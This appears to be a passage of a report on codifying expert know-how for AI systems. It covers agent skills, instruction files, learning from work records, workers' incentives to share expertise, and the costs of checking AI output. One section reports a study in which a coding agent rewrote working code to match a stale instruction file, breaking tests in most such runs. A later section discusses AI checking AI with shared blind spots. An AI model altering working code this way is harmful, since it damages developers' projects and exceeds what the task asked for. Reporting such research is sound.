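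All these tests may also overstate or understate how well models write the skills companies need. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that in Li and colleagues' design, the model writes its skill after seeing the task and uses it immediately. A company needs skills that work on later tasks, such as claims it has not yet received.

### Instruction files for code

Instruction files have a weaker record than skills. Gloaguen and colleagues tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such files. Each agent worked without a file, with a model-generated file, and with the developers' file.

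Compared with having no instruction file, files written by developers raised the agents' success rate by 2.4 percent on average, and generated files lowered it by 2 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was. Both kinds made the agents do more work. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average cost per task was $1.15 without a file, $1.30 with a developer-written file and $1.33 with a generated one.

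The agents followed the instructions. When the file mentioned a tool called uv, they used it an average of 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. But overviews of the code did not help them find the relevant files sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to write down only what the project's other documents omit, such as unusual conventions.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex, in which success rates stayed between 53 and 59 percent whether or not the agents had project documentation. The near misses that Khatri inspected suggest why the files made so little difference. In those runs, the agents knew enough about the project but chose a poor design or made a programming error. With 17 tasks at most, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. One file seemed to save time by warning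 that the full set of tests took over 20 minutes. Claude then ran the full set less often and finished about a quarter sooner, though that result is based on five tasks.

Software was also among the fields where skills helped least in Li and colleagues' benchmark. A coding agent can read the code itself and was trained on a lot of similar code, so a written description adds little. The experiments with instruction files measured only whether the code passed its tests. A file that made agents follow the team's style could save reviewers many corrections without changing the pass rate.

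### Upkeep and stale files

Studies differ on how often instruction files change, partly because they cover different tools. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) cites research that found frequent, small additions. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites one study in which developers never changed most rule files for the Cursor editor after adding them, and another in which CLAUDE.md files kept accumulating instructions. Recording the reason for each instruction made the instruction easier to delete later.

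*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites research on 441 company code repositories, where 73.8 percent of AI configuration files had never changed after being added. DEC's maintainers, by contrast, changed about half of XCON's rules every year. Some of the company files may be too new to need changes or may describe stable practices, but these figures don't distinguish such files from neglected ones. In 23.0 percent of 356 public repositories, an automatic checker found references to code that no longer existed. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) notes that this check covers only the names of code elements, so a file can pass it and still describe the program's structure wrongly.

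Xu and Wu tested what agents do with an outdated instruction file. They built 40 small projects in which the file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol followed the file in 90.1 percent of their choices. Claude pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex altered working code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and 17 of those 20 runs broke the project's original tests.

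Xu and Wu attribute this to training that ranks instructions above anything an agent reads while working, which protects the agent from malicious text in files and web pages. When they added a one-sentence instruction to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the file and to report the difference, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent. In every test project, however, the instruction file was outdated and the code was current. If a team had just adopted a new convention and updated the file first, the same instruction would lead the agent to follow the old convention.

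Ownership is simpler for code than for most other work, because a developer who changes the code can correct the instruction file in the same edit. Bakal suggests that the people who use skills maintain them as a shared resource, but a shared file can easily go unchecked. At the insurer, the adjuster would be the first to know that the fraud team now wants claims on policies up to 60 days old, but the analyst controls the skill. If nobody tells the analyst, the agent will keep using 30 days, and nothing in the claim files will show that the limit has changed.

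## Learning know-how from records of expert work, 2023 to 2026

A skill or an instruction file contains only what somebody managed to put into words. An insurer also has thousands of old claim files that show what its adjusters did. If a model can find the pattern in those files, the adjusters may not have to explain it. The model could write the pattern down as guidance for other people or imitate it.

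### Guidance written from 320 tutoring exchanges

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of guidance on replying to children's mistakes in mathematics, one that a model inferred from experts' behavior and one that experts gave in interviews.

They used 700 real exchanges between tutors and elementary-school students, which Wang and colleagues had published earlier. Each ended with a student's mistake and a novice tutor's reply. Wang's team had also asked expert tutors what they would have written instead. In one exchange, a student said that someone who had four cookies and ate three had ten left. The novice praised the attempt and awarded a point, while the expert praised it and then suggested drawing four cookies and erasing three.

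Wang's team had separately interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step framework. The tutor infers the type of error, picks a strategy and identifies the intention behind it, choosing from a list of options at each step.

Cho's team gave GPT-4o 320 of the exchanges, the most that fit in one prompt, with both the novice's and the expert's reply. Asked to extract how expert teachers think, GPT-4o wrote eight steps, such as acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. It could not have copied the interview framework, because its training data ended about two weeks before the framework appeared online. GPT-4o also wrote one version without seeing any exchanges and a three-step version from the exchanges.

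In the first test, GPT-4o used each set of guidance to reply to 122 new mistakes. The team had reserved 280 exchanges for testing but left out those that did not include enough of the original problem. In the second test, 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics each read one set of guidance, or none, and replied to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and scored its own replies for how human they sounded.

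| Guidance | Model's replies: gain over no guidance | Novices' replies: points below the experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.843 |
| Framework from expert interviews | 0.470 | 0.429 |
| Written by GPT-4o without exchanges | 0.432 | 0.482 |
| Written by GPT-4o from 320 exchanges | 0.716 | −0.088 |
| The same, with only three steps | 0.623 | 0.463 |

The guidance from the 320 exchanges did best in both tests. The model scored 0.246 points higher with it than with the interview framework. The novices' gap to the experts was 0.517 points smaller with it than with the framework. They scored about as well as the experts had, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that they had caught up.

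With only one to three exchanges, the model's replies scored near or below the experts' and varied a lot. With more exchanges, they consistently scored higher, until adding more stopped helping.

### Caring replies and useful ones

Most of the advantage over the interview framework came from tone. In the first test, the replies scored 0.448 points higher for caring and 0.119 higher for sounding human. They also scored 0.170 higher for usefulness, but not significantly so. In the second test, the novices' gap in caring was 0.818 points smaller, with no significant difference in usefulness. A tutor's most valuable skill is presumably working out what the student has misunderstood, and the experiment doesn't show that the model captured this better than the interviews did.

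Cho and colleagues take their results as support for Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell. But the four tutors had talked about caring in their interviews, and the resulting framework lists "Encourage the student" and "Motivate the student" among about twenty other strategies and intentions. In GPT-4o's version, the first step was to acknowledge the student's effort, which a beginner can do immediately, and about 60 percent of replies from novices who used it opened with a phrase such as "Good try." Someone could have moved encouragement to the top of the interview framework in a few minutes, so part of the difference may come from how the two documents were written rather than from what the experts could say.

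A comparison with general tutoring tips from two university web pages gives better evidence that the model learned something from the exchanges. Replies based on the tips scored about as well overall as those based on the 320 exchanges, but the guidance from the exchanges scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher for usefulness. When the team gave GPT-4o a searchable collection of all 420 exchanges set aside for training, its guidance scored higher overall than the tips from either web page.

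The exchanges may help newer models less. The team repeated the first test with two Claude models from 2025, and guidance from the exchanges again beat the interview framework. But that guidance was not significantly better than what the same models wrote without seeing the exchanges. The models may have learned enough about tutoring in pretraining, which could have included the paper by Wang's team. An older and weaker Claude model wrote guidance that did worse than the framework.

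The scores are less reliable for usefulness than for caring. Eight people with tutoring experience rated 40 of the replies, and their rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-4o had also preferred mostly wrong answers in the mathematics experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues. Scoring the replies with Grok, a model from xAI, gave similar results, so GPT-4o was probably not just favoring its own wording. No student saw the replies, so nobody knows which would have helped a child learn.

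The expert replies also took labor, because the tutoring company's records contained only the novices' answers and Wang's team had to commission the experts' replies. At three minutes each, 320 expert replies would take 16 hours, while four two-hour interviews would take 8 hours of the experts' time, plus the time needed to turn the answers into a framework. Learning from behavior saves expert hours only if the experts were going to do the work anyway.

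### Spreading the habits of the best support staff

Customer support produces records of expert work every day. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 people who answered small businesses' technical questions by chat for a large software company. Most worked in the Philippines. From late 2020, the company gradually gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested replies, which they could send, edit or ignore.

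The assistant's developer trained it on past conversations labeled with their results, such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. The training gave more weight to conversations by top performers, who tend to ask more questions before offering a solution and know how to calm an angry customer. Because the assistant learned from their conversations, nobody had to interview them about when to do either.

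The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average, from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth of workers improved by 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant change in output and a small drop in quality. New workers with the assistant did as well after two months as those without it did after more than six months. The weaker workers also began to write more like the stronger ones.

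Some of these habits lasted when software failures made the assistant unavailable. Workers who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, while those who had mostly ignored it did not. Failures were rare, so the estimates are noisy, but the result fits Ryle's view that people learn procedures gradually through practice. The company did not assign most workers to the assistant at random, though a small randomized pilot gave similar results.

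Workers attended a three-hour training session on the assistant. With a 15 percent productivity gain, a worker makes up that time in about 20 hours of work. This estimate excludes the labor of building the assistant, which included some codification. The developer also trained it to express empathy, link to the right technical documents and avoid unprofessional language, and someone had to decide that these behaviors mattered.

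The company also already measured which workers were good at the job. An insurer would find this harder, because an undetected fraudulent claim looks like an honest one in its files. A model trained on those files would learn to approve similar fraudulent claims.

A similar assistant had smaller effects at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week randomized trial from early 2024 with 5,940 support workers, all in their first year. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it.

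| Measure | Effect of having the assistant |
|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 7.9% shorter |
| Length of the whole chat | 1.1% shorter |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 0.042 points higher |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | no significant change |

Workers used the suggestions in about a fifth of their chats, and Ni and colleagues estimate that the effects of actually using them were roughly four times as large. Even then, customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem. As in the tutoring experiment, the replies earned better ratings, but there was no clear evidence that they dealt better with the underlying problem.

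When the best-rated fifth of Alibaba's workers had the assistant, their ratings fell and more of their customers came back for more help. These workers were handling several chats at once, and they spent longer away from each customer when they used the suggestions. A company that wants to spread its best workers' habits therefore has little reason to give those workers the assistant.

Letting top performers work without the assistant would also help maintain the records used to train it, with little loss, because they gain almost nothing from using it. The software company trained later versions of the assistant on top performers' conversations. Over time, these workers followed more of its suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If the best workers copy the assistant's suggestions, the new records contain less of their own know-how, and later versions may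 handle new problems badly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this concern, though they found no decline during their study.

### Interviews by a model

Some know-how never gets into a chat or a file, so somebody still has to ask for it. Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, designed an AI agent to ask employees. The agent had to document a database table given only the names of the table and its columns, and different employees might know what different columns meant.

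The agent works in a loop:

1. It greets an employee and asks a question about the table.
2. It adds the answer to its description of the table.
3. It scores the description from 0 to 10 and lists what is missing.
4. It asks the same person another question or moves to someone else.

The agent starts with junior staff to avoid bothering their managers. If an employee mentions a colleague who might know more, it talks to that colleague next.

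Zuin's team tested the agent only on simulated companies of 20 to 200 employees, where a language model played every employee. In each company, one person started with all the facts about the table, and software spread them to others roughly the way a disease spreads. Over 864 runs, the agent's final description mentioned every column 94.9 percent of the time. In the largest companies, the agent reached the person who knew everything in only 14 percent of runs, so it usually pieced the description together from people who each knew a part.

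The agent knew the column names from the start, so mentioning a column is a low standard. The agent's average score for its own work fell from 7.4 to 6.7 out of 10 when its scoring prompt included the true description.

The simulated employees also had their share of the facts in writing and always had time to answer. The test therefore shows that the agent can find people and combine their answers, but not that it can draw out knowledge an expert has never put into words. It also provides little evidence about the problem Narayanan and colleagues observed at the fashion company, where developers could not require their colleagues to meet. Zuin and colleagues mention a trial with real staff at the AI company Kunumi, but say only in general terms that documentation improved.

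The agent saves the interviewer's time but not the time of the employees who answer. In a company of 200, it contacted employees an average of 36 times per table. If each contact takes ten minutes, one table requires six hours of staff time, and 500 tables require 3,000 hours. Companies with many informal ties between departments needed fewer than half as many contacts as those with none.

### Recording work as people do it

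Instead of asking staff questions, an employer can record what they do on their computers. In April 2026 Meta began installing software called the Model Capability Initiative on its US employees' computers. It recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related programs and websites, and took occasional screenshots. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters story, describes the internal memos about the software.

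Meta wanted to train agents to use a computer the way people do, including choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. According to one memo to employees, they could help "simply by doing their daily work." Recording makes sense for this kind of skill because few people could describe how they move a mouse through a menu. In Collins's terms, this is somatic knowledge.

Recording takes almost no extra time from the people being recorded, but somebody has to keep passwords, medical details and private messages out of the data. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), an engineer discovered that people across Meta could open what its employee-tracking software had collected, including private conversations. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reported the program's suspension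 on June 22, about two months after Meta announced the program.

The program, which many employees had opposed, was still suspended in mid-September. Meta said taking part would be optional if the program resumed. The company has not said whether it trained a model on the data, so the program provides no evidence yet of how much know-how such recordings contain.

### Reasons, rejected options and rare cases

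A complete recording of someone's screen can still omit most of what the person was thinking. *Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) describes a system in which employees' AI assistants exchange what they have learned while helping with everyday work. If one engineer solved a login problem in March, another engineer's assistant could find the reasoning in June without interrupting anyone. Sundaresan built a prototype but did not measure whether it saved time. He calls what the assistants capture "residues" of tacit knowledge, because people reveal only some of their reasoning as they work. In his view, the method can capture part of what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, but not the somatic or collective kinds.

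Reasons are often impossible to recover from decisions alone. Suppose an adjuster referred 20 claims to the fraud team, all with both a new policy and an oddly worded letter, and paid 300 others that had neither. These records fit at least three rules: refer new policies, refer odd letters, or refer only claims with both. The rules give different results for a claim with a new policy and an ordinary letter. Another thousand files like the first 320 would not show which rule the adjuster used, but the adjuster could probably explain it in a minute.

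Records also omit the options that the expert rejected. The file shows that the adjuster referred a claim, but not that the adjuster decided against phoning the customer first because a call would give a dishonest customer time to prepare. A model that learned from the file might recommend the call.

Rare cases are a problem of numbers. If a type of fraud appears once in every 1,000 files, the chance that a collection of n files contains no example is:

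**Chance of no example = 0.999ⁿ**

The chance that 320 files, the size of Cho's sample, include no example of such a fraud is 73 percent. An insurer would need about 3,000 files to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. At 2,000 files a year, collecting them would take a year and a half, and one example may not be enough to learn from. The support assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied made no suggestions on topics with too little data, which left the least familiar problems to the workers. An adjuster who remembers one such fraud from ten years ago can describe it in an interview.

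Records of corrections contain more information than records of finished work. If an agent proposes paying a claim and the adjuster changes this to a referral, the file shows both the adjuster's choice and the option the adjuster rejected. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, similarly told staff that agents should learn from the moments when people felt the need to step in. The file still lacks the adjuster's reason unless the adjuster adds it. An adjuster who corrected one in ten of 2,000 files a year and took a minute to explain each correction would spend a little over three hours a year on explanations.

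## Why workers share or withhold expertise

Explaining corrections takes an adjuster little time, but how much an agent learns from the explanations depends partly on whether the adjuster wants it to learn. Besides spending time, people who put their know-how into an AI system may make themselves easier to replace.

Suppose an insurer pays an adjuster $1,000 in wages for ten hours of interviews. The adjuster thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the finished AI system will lead to a $15,000 pay cut, an expected loss of $3,000, or three times the wages for the interviews. The adjuster earns the same $1,000 whether or not they mention the most useful exceptions, and the insurer records ten hours either way. Leaving exceptions out adds to the work of checking the system later, if anyone notices they are missing.

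Employers have wanted workers' unwritten knowledge for more than a century. *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes how Frederick Winslow Taylor, an early management consultant, sent managers with stopwatches and notebooks onto American factory floors to record it.

Organizational researchers use the term "knowledge hiding" for deliberately concealing knowledge from colleagues. Sundaresan cites research that found it widespread and linked it to competition, a feeling of owning what one knows, and abusive treatment. But he adds that most tacit knowledge goes unshared because people are busy, nobody asks them, or they do not know who could use it. An employer who finds little in writing therefore shouldn't assume that staff are hiding something.

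### How sharing can weaken a worker's position

Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, built an economic model of workers whose employer trains AI on records of their work. It covers two periods, which could be two years:

1. The firm and the worker agree on a wage for year 1. The wage cannot depend on how much know-how the worker contributes, because the firm does not know what the worker knows.
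2. The worker decides how much to contribute. Holding back takes some effort, such as keeping conversations off recorded channels.
3. The firm trains an AI system on the records from year 1.
4. The two sides bargain over the wage for year 2, which neither could commit to earlier. If they fail to agree, the firm can use the AI in the worker's place.

Without AI, the firm would get nothing from an empty position. With AI it has less to lose if the talks fail, so it can hold out for a lower wage:

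**Wage in year 2 = γ × (θ − α)**

Here θ is what the worker can produce in a year, α is what the AI could produce in the same position, and γ is the worker's share of the gain from reaching an agreement. If the AI could produce more than the worker, the wage is zero.

In this invented example, an adjuster can produce work worth $100,000 a year and gets half of the gain from any agreement. An AI trained on everything the adjuster knows could produce $60,000 worth, and one trained on half of it could produce $30,000 worth. Holding back half of that knowledge takes effort that the adjuster values at $5,000.

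| | No AI | AI, adjuster unaware of the training | AI, adjuster holds back half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output in year 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Output in year 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wage in year 1 | 50 | 50 | 42.5 |
| Wage in year 2 | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| Adjuster's total, less effort | 100 | 70 | 72.5 |
| Insurer's total | 100 | 130 | 72.5 |

Once the first wage is set, an adjuster who knows about the training will withhold half of their expertise, because doing so takes an effort of 5 and raises the next wage from 20 to 35. Both sides expect this when they negotiate the first wage. That wage gives the adjuster half of what the year's work adds after subtracting the effort (22.5), plus 5 for the effort and 15 to make up for the lower next wage. Total output falls from 200 to 150, and each side is 27.5 worse off than it would be without AI.

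The insurer would therefore gain by promising not to train on the adjuster's work, provided the adjuster believed it.

The AI adds no output in this example because it is worse than the adjuster. If it could outperform some of the staff, the gain might outweigh what the insurer loses through withholding. Cullen and colleagues prove that everyone loses only under strict conditions, including that workers lose nothing by withholding and that the AI never outperforms anyone. In their model, workers also have less reason to withhold when their colleagues have already shared a lot, because one more person's knowledge then improves the AI less.

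### Turning down $10

Cullen and colleagues also ran an experiment, which they revised between drafts. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarizes the March 30, 2026 version. The researchers recruited 971 participants through Prolific and showed half of them a video explaining that developers can train AI on records of people's work, including their answers to surveys. The others saw a similar video that did not mention training. The researchers then offered everyone a $10 bonus for permission to use their past survey data.

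Participants who had learned about AI training were more likely to refuse the bonus (41 percent, compared with 25 percent of the control group) and less willing to take future surveys at their existing pay.

This is better evidence than answers to a question about intentions, because refusing cost the participants money. Taking surveys is also paid work that AI could replace. But survey answers are very different from an adjuster's judgment. Also, 59 percent of the informed group took the money. The result seems to depend on how the researchers ask, too. In the September 2025 draft, which reports on 1,039 workers, they offered no bonus when they asked for permission to use that day's answers. Nearly everyone agreed, and the video reduced agreement by only about 3 percent.

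The 2025 survey also asked participants about their main jobs. More than 80 percent said they had knowledge that their employer had not documented, in areas such as dealing with clients. The video increased an index of unwillingness to share such knowledge by 35 percent, though the index measures only what people said they would do.

### Individual and collective ownership

One proposed remedy is to let workers own the data their work produces. In the 2025 survey, about two-thirds of participants who had seen the AI-training video liked individual ownership, which would let each worker sell or withhold their own data. About 46 percent liked collective ownership, and a similar share liked a ban on using work data for AI.

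In the model, individual ownership can leave workers worse off than having no AI. Suppose three adjusters are equally skilled and the AI learns the same things from each one's files. An adjuster who cannot agree on a wage can withdraw their own files. But the insurer still has the files from the other two, so its AI is just as good as before and the right to withdraw gives the adjuster no bargaining power.

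Under collective ownership, the three adjusters bargain together. If talks fail, the insurer loses all the files and has no AI to fall back on. The table gives each adjuster's wage in year 2, in thousands of dollars, for an AI that could produce either 60 or 120 in one position.

| | AI produces 60 | AI produces 120 |
|---|---|---|
| No use of AI | 50 | 50 |
| Individual ownership | 20 | 0 |
| Collective ownership | 50 | 60 |

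Both kinds of ownership remove the reason to withhold, since contributing more no longer lowers a worker's own wage. But under individual ownership, each worker's data lowers the other workers' wages. The 2025 survey offers tentative evidence of this, though its estimates are imprecise. Workers who had learned about AI training asked for $13 more than the control group to complete a long survey that would help build an AI model. When people were reminded that the researchers might use someone else's data instead, the difference was only $4.

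The model leaves out much of what would make collective ownership difficult. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that workers who contribute very different amounts may quarrel over how to split the money, and that workers usually create the data with their employer's equipment and intellectual property. The model has only one employer, so workers can't take a better offer elsewhere. It also focuses on outcomes in which everyone keeps a job, even when the AI is better at it, but many workers mainly fear losing theirs. *Employees Won't Embrace AI While Leaders Keep Them Guessing* (Swanback, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which people in 34 of 37 countries expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

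Workers may do better if the firm cannot train its AI without their help. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) models a worker who can cooperate, shirk, or keep working normally while obstructing the training, for example by leaving exceptions unlabeled. Because the job will end once the training is finished, the threat of dismissal deters the worker less than usual. The firm must therefore pay more to prevent shirking, and the worker gains from training a replacement. A firm that can offer only wages may respond by slowing the training. Gans and Landry find that a bonus paid on completion would remove both the delay and the worker's extra gain, as long as the worker trusts the firm to pay it.

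The two models differ mainly in how replaceable each worker's knowledge is. The only adjuster who understands marine claims has strong bargaining power, while one of 300 people handling ordinary car claims has almost none. The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) recommends formal ways for workers to influence how employers use AI, and laws to discourage "expertise theft" by supporting workers' ownership of their capabilities. If Cullen and colleagues are right, the car-claims staff would need to exercise that ownership as a group to benefit from it.

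### Releasing a skill to people or to AI

*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people treat requests from AI and from other people differently. Its 61 participants, full-time professionals in human resources, management, sales and marketing, each received a simulated task from their own field. A salesperson, for example, had to answer a customer who wanted a bigger discount than the salesperson was allowed to approve.

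Participants wrote what they would do and why, then answered questions from two simulated coworkers. A language model turned these explanations and answers into a draft agent skill, which the participants could correct. Finally, they decided whether their organization could add the material to a shared collection. The researchers had randomly assigned each participant to a collection for human professionals or one for AI systems.

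| Decision | For people | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed any reuse | 30 of 31 (97%) | 23 of 30 (77%) |
| Released their proposed solution* | 87% | 87% |
| Released their written reasoning* | 90% | 87% |
| Released their conversations* | 63% | 65% |

\* Among those who allowed any reuse.

People who agreed to share released much the same material to either audience. They held back conversations more often than other material, mainly because these could contain private feelings or feedback about employees. Their concern seems to be more about privacy than about AI.

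Participants in the AI group expected more strongly than those in the other group that sharing their expertise would reduce the influence it gave them. Five of the 30 in the AI group mentioned the risk of being replaced, compared with one of the 31 in the other.

Song and colleagues also asked which conditions would make participants more willing to share, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant no change:

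| Condition | For people | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Credit when someone reuses the material | 4.97 | 6.07 |
| Power to review, correct, restrict or withdraw it | 5.26 | 6.03 |

These ratings are predictions, because nobody in the experiment received credit or control. Some participants preferred to stay anonymous, so a company that attached everyone's name to their skills could discourage some workers from sharing.

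The main result comes from seven refusals in one group and one in the other. If one of the seven had agreed, the difference would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second decision, whether to add the material to an actual public collection, gave broadly similar results. But participants were sharing an hour's work on an invented case, with no manager watching and no job at stake. An employer may also collect such material without asking, as Meta did when it recorded its employees' keystrokes.

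### A trial of credit and promotion

A trial at a large consulting firm may show whether credit works in practice. The firm planned to invite about 5,000 employees in roughly 300 teams to create AI agents trained on their own knowledge, according to the trial's public registry entry, *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026).

The firm tells half the teams that creators can receive recognition, career advancement and intellectual property that they can take with them if they leave, and doesn't mention such rewards to the other half. It also tells a random half of the employees that it may combine similar agents, and would then share any credit in proportion to each person's contribution. It tells the rest that their agents will compete.

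The main outcome is whether people sign up. Employees also say whether their decision would depend on how many similar colleagues join, which tests the model's prediction that when some workers share their expertise, others become more willing to. The researchers expect 10 to 20 percent of those invited to respond, or 500 to 1,000 people. People curious about AI may be more likely to respond. The trial offers recognition, promotion and intellectual property together, so it cannot show which of them matters most.

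The registry lists the trial as ongoing, with an end date of July 2027, and gives no results. Song and colleagues write that a 2026 version of *Labor as Capital* includes a field experiment. The Harvard Business School AI Institute does not mention one in its summary of the March version, so a later draft may contain more evidence from real workplaces.

### Why many workers share anyway

Three-quarters of the participants asked to share with AI agreed, some gladly. One said that AI was useful at work because it drew on other people's contributions, and wanted to contribute in return. About half of the group sharing with people mentioned helping others. One salesperson saw "no reason to gatekeep my sales tactics."

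Sharing can also make an expert's own job easier, as "Phil in a box" did for Phil at Eli Lilly. Cullen and colleagues' model leaves out such benefits, as well as pride in doing a job well, so it probably overstates how much workers withhold when they feel secure in their workplace.

### The employer's claim to the records

Employers also have a reasonable claim to the records, because they pay for the work and the computer systems and answer to clients if confidential information gets out. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither side can simply claim to own the expertise, because workers develop their judgment with the help of colleagues, clients and company resources.

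US law mostly favors the employer. Under the "work for hire" doctrine, a company owns the copyright in what employees produce as part of their jobs, and state privacy laws often don't cover employment data. In the 2025 survey by Cullen and colleagues, half of the control group agreed that an employer should own work products, including recordings of how people do their jobs, and only 14 percent disagreed. However, lawmakers designed the work for hire doctrine for finished products such as reports, at a time when recordings of someone's working habits had little value.

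Even if the two sides agreed on who owned what, they might be unable to separate it. Ekelhart and colleagues give the example of a support worker who corrects an AI reply by applying an approved exception for customers in hardship:

1. The software stores the original reply and the correction in a log.
2. A quality team turns the correction into a model answer.
3. Developers use the two replies as training data for an AI component.
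4. They build the component into the company's next assistant.

The log records which worker made a correction, and the company could delete the correction or give the worker a copy. Training on the correction makes tiny changes to many of the model's parameters, and no current method can reliably remove one person's contribution from them. Deleting logs after 90 days therefore achieves little if the company trained a model on them in the second week. In Europe, the right to data portability covers personal data that workers have provided but not what a system has inferred from it.

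Ekelhart and colleagues recommend recording who contributed each item when it enters the system, and storing the general lesson separately from the client's details. Software can do some of the sorting when an employee leaves, but a person still has to decide what is the worker's own craft and what belongs to the company or a client. At one minute per entry, reviewing 1,000 entries left behind by an adjuster would take about 17 hours.

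## Who checks the output, and how long it takes

An expert who reviews an AI system's output can apply know-how that nobody has written down. An adjuster who never managed to explain why some letters "read wrong" can still overrule an AI agent's decision to pay a claim. A company that skips part of the set-up effort may therefore have to make up for it later by reviewing outputs one at a time. The people who do this work are overseers, who specify, review, correct or answer for the work of an AI system. If most companies rely on overseers in this way, foundation models have moved much of the labor of codification into checking instead of removing it.

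### Two costs for every task

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, built an economic model around this idea. Each task has two costs:

**Cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)**

**Cost to verify = checker's wage × time until mistakes show ÷ checker's experience**

Available knowledge includes public information and a company's own records. A typing error in a program can show up within milliseconds, while a bad investment can take years to show. Experience makes checking faster because an expert can often foresee a problem before it happens.

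This cost to verify is broader than c, the checking effort in the formula for total hours. It covers the whole period in which the checker is responsible for an undiscovered mistake. An adjuster may approve a payment in five minutes but remain responsible for it for two years.

A firm automates a task when that costs less than a person's wage. It pays for checking when the cost is below the most it is willing to spend on checking that task. The two decisions produce four zones, shown here with invented insurance examples:

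| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: finding missing pages in a claim | Runaway Risk Zone: approving claims whose fraud may surface years later |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: repairing a burned kitchen | Pure Tacit Zone: choosing which markets to enter over the next decade |

The "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. If AI could cheaply do 80 percent of tasks and people could afford to check 50 percent, the gap would be 30 points. More computing power raises the share AI can do toward 100 percent, but the share people can check depends on how many experienced people there are. Competition pushes firms to use AI even for tasks they can't afford to check, because much of the damage from a hidden mistake falls on others.

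Checking also has a side effect that Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse." When experts correct an AI system, they produce edits, code reviews and audit logs that a company can use for training. Checking protects today's output but also makes the expert's own work cheaper to automate later. Experts as a group would gain by withholding their corrections, but few have unique knowledge, so if one refuses, another takes the fee. The adjusters who handle ordinary car claims were just as easy to replace under individual ownership of data.

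If the curse works this way, part of the checking burden is temporary. After the adjuster has corrected twenty claims in which a customer had just tripled the coverage, the agent may handle the next one correctly. The adjuster would then need to check only the kinds of cases that nobody has seen before.

### What the model derives and what it assumes

The formulas imply that as computing power grows without limit, AI can cheaply do every task. They also imply that the share of work that is both automated and checked can never exceed the share that people can afford to check, so losing experienced checkers can only shrink it.

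But computing power appears only in the first formula. Catalini and colleagues take its growth as given and assume that checking depends on human time and experience. Their conclusion that checking becomes the bottleneck therefore largely follows from these assumptions. They treat the Codifier's Curse as an extension to the core model, to keep the mathematics manageable.

They also consider letting AI check AI. The cost of checking then falls toward zero as computing gets cheaper, and the measured gap closes. But this could be an illusion, because a checker trained on the same data as the AI doing the work may accept the same plausible mistake. They therefore add a penalty for shared blind spots and assume it is much greater than 1, so AI systems drift away from what people want much faster under AI checking than under human checking. If the penalty were 1, AI checking would remove the bottleneck.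 The forecast depends heavily on this number, which probably varies widely from task to task.

Another assumption concerns how people become good checkers. In the core model, experience comes from doing the work or practicing it in simulations, and it fades at a constant rate:

**Long-run experience = hours of practice per year ÷ share of experience lost per year**

An adjuster who handles claims for 1,000 hours a year and loses 10 percent of their experience annually would settle at 10,000 hours. If automation cut claims handling to 200 hours a year, experience would eventually fall to 2,000 hours, and at the same wage each check would cost five times as much. The formula doesn't count hours spent checking as experience. An adjuster who reviews 2,000 decisions a year surely learns something from them, though probably less than from handling the claims.

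Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that checking is sometimes far easier than doing the work, as with a mathematical proof. They also recommend tools that expose mistakes sooner. But hiring more experienced checkers may not lower the cost. If an expert with twice the experience needs half the time but earns three times as much per hour, each check costs 50 percent more.

### Reviewing a seven-hour task

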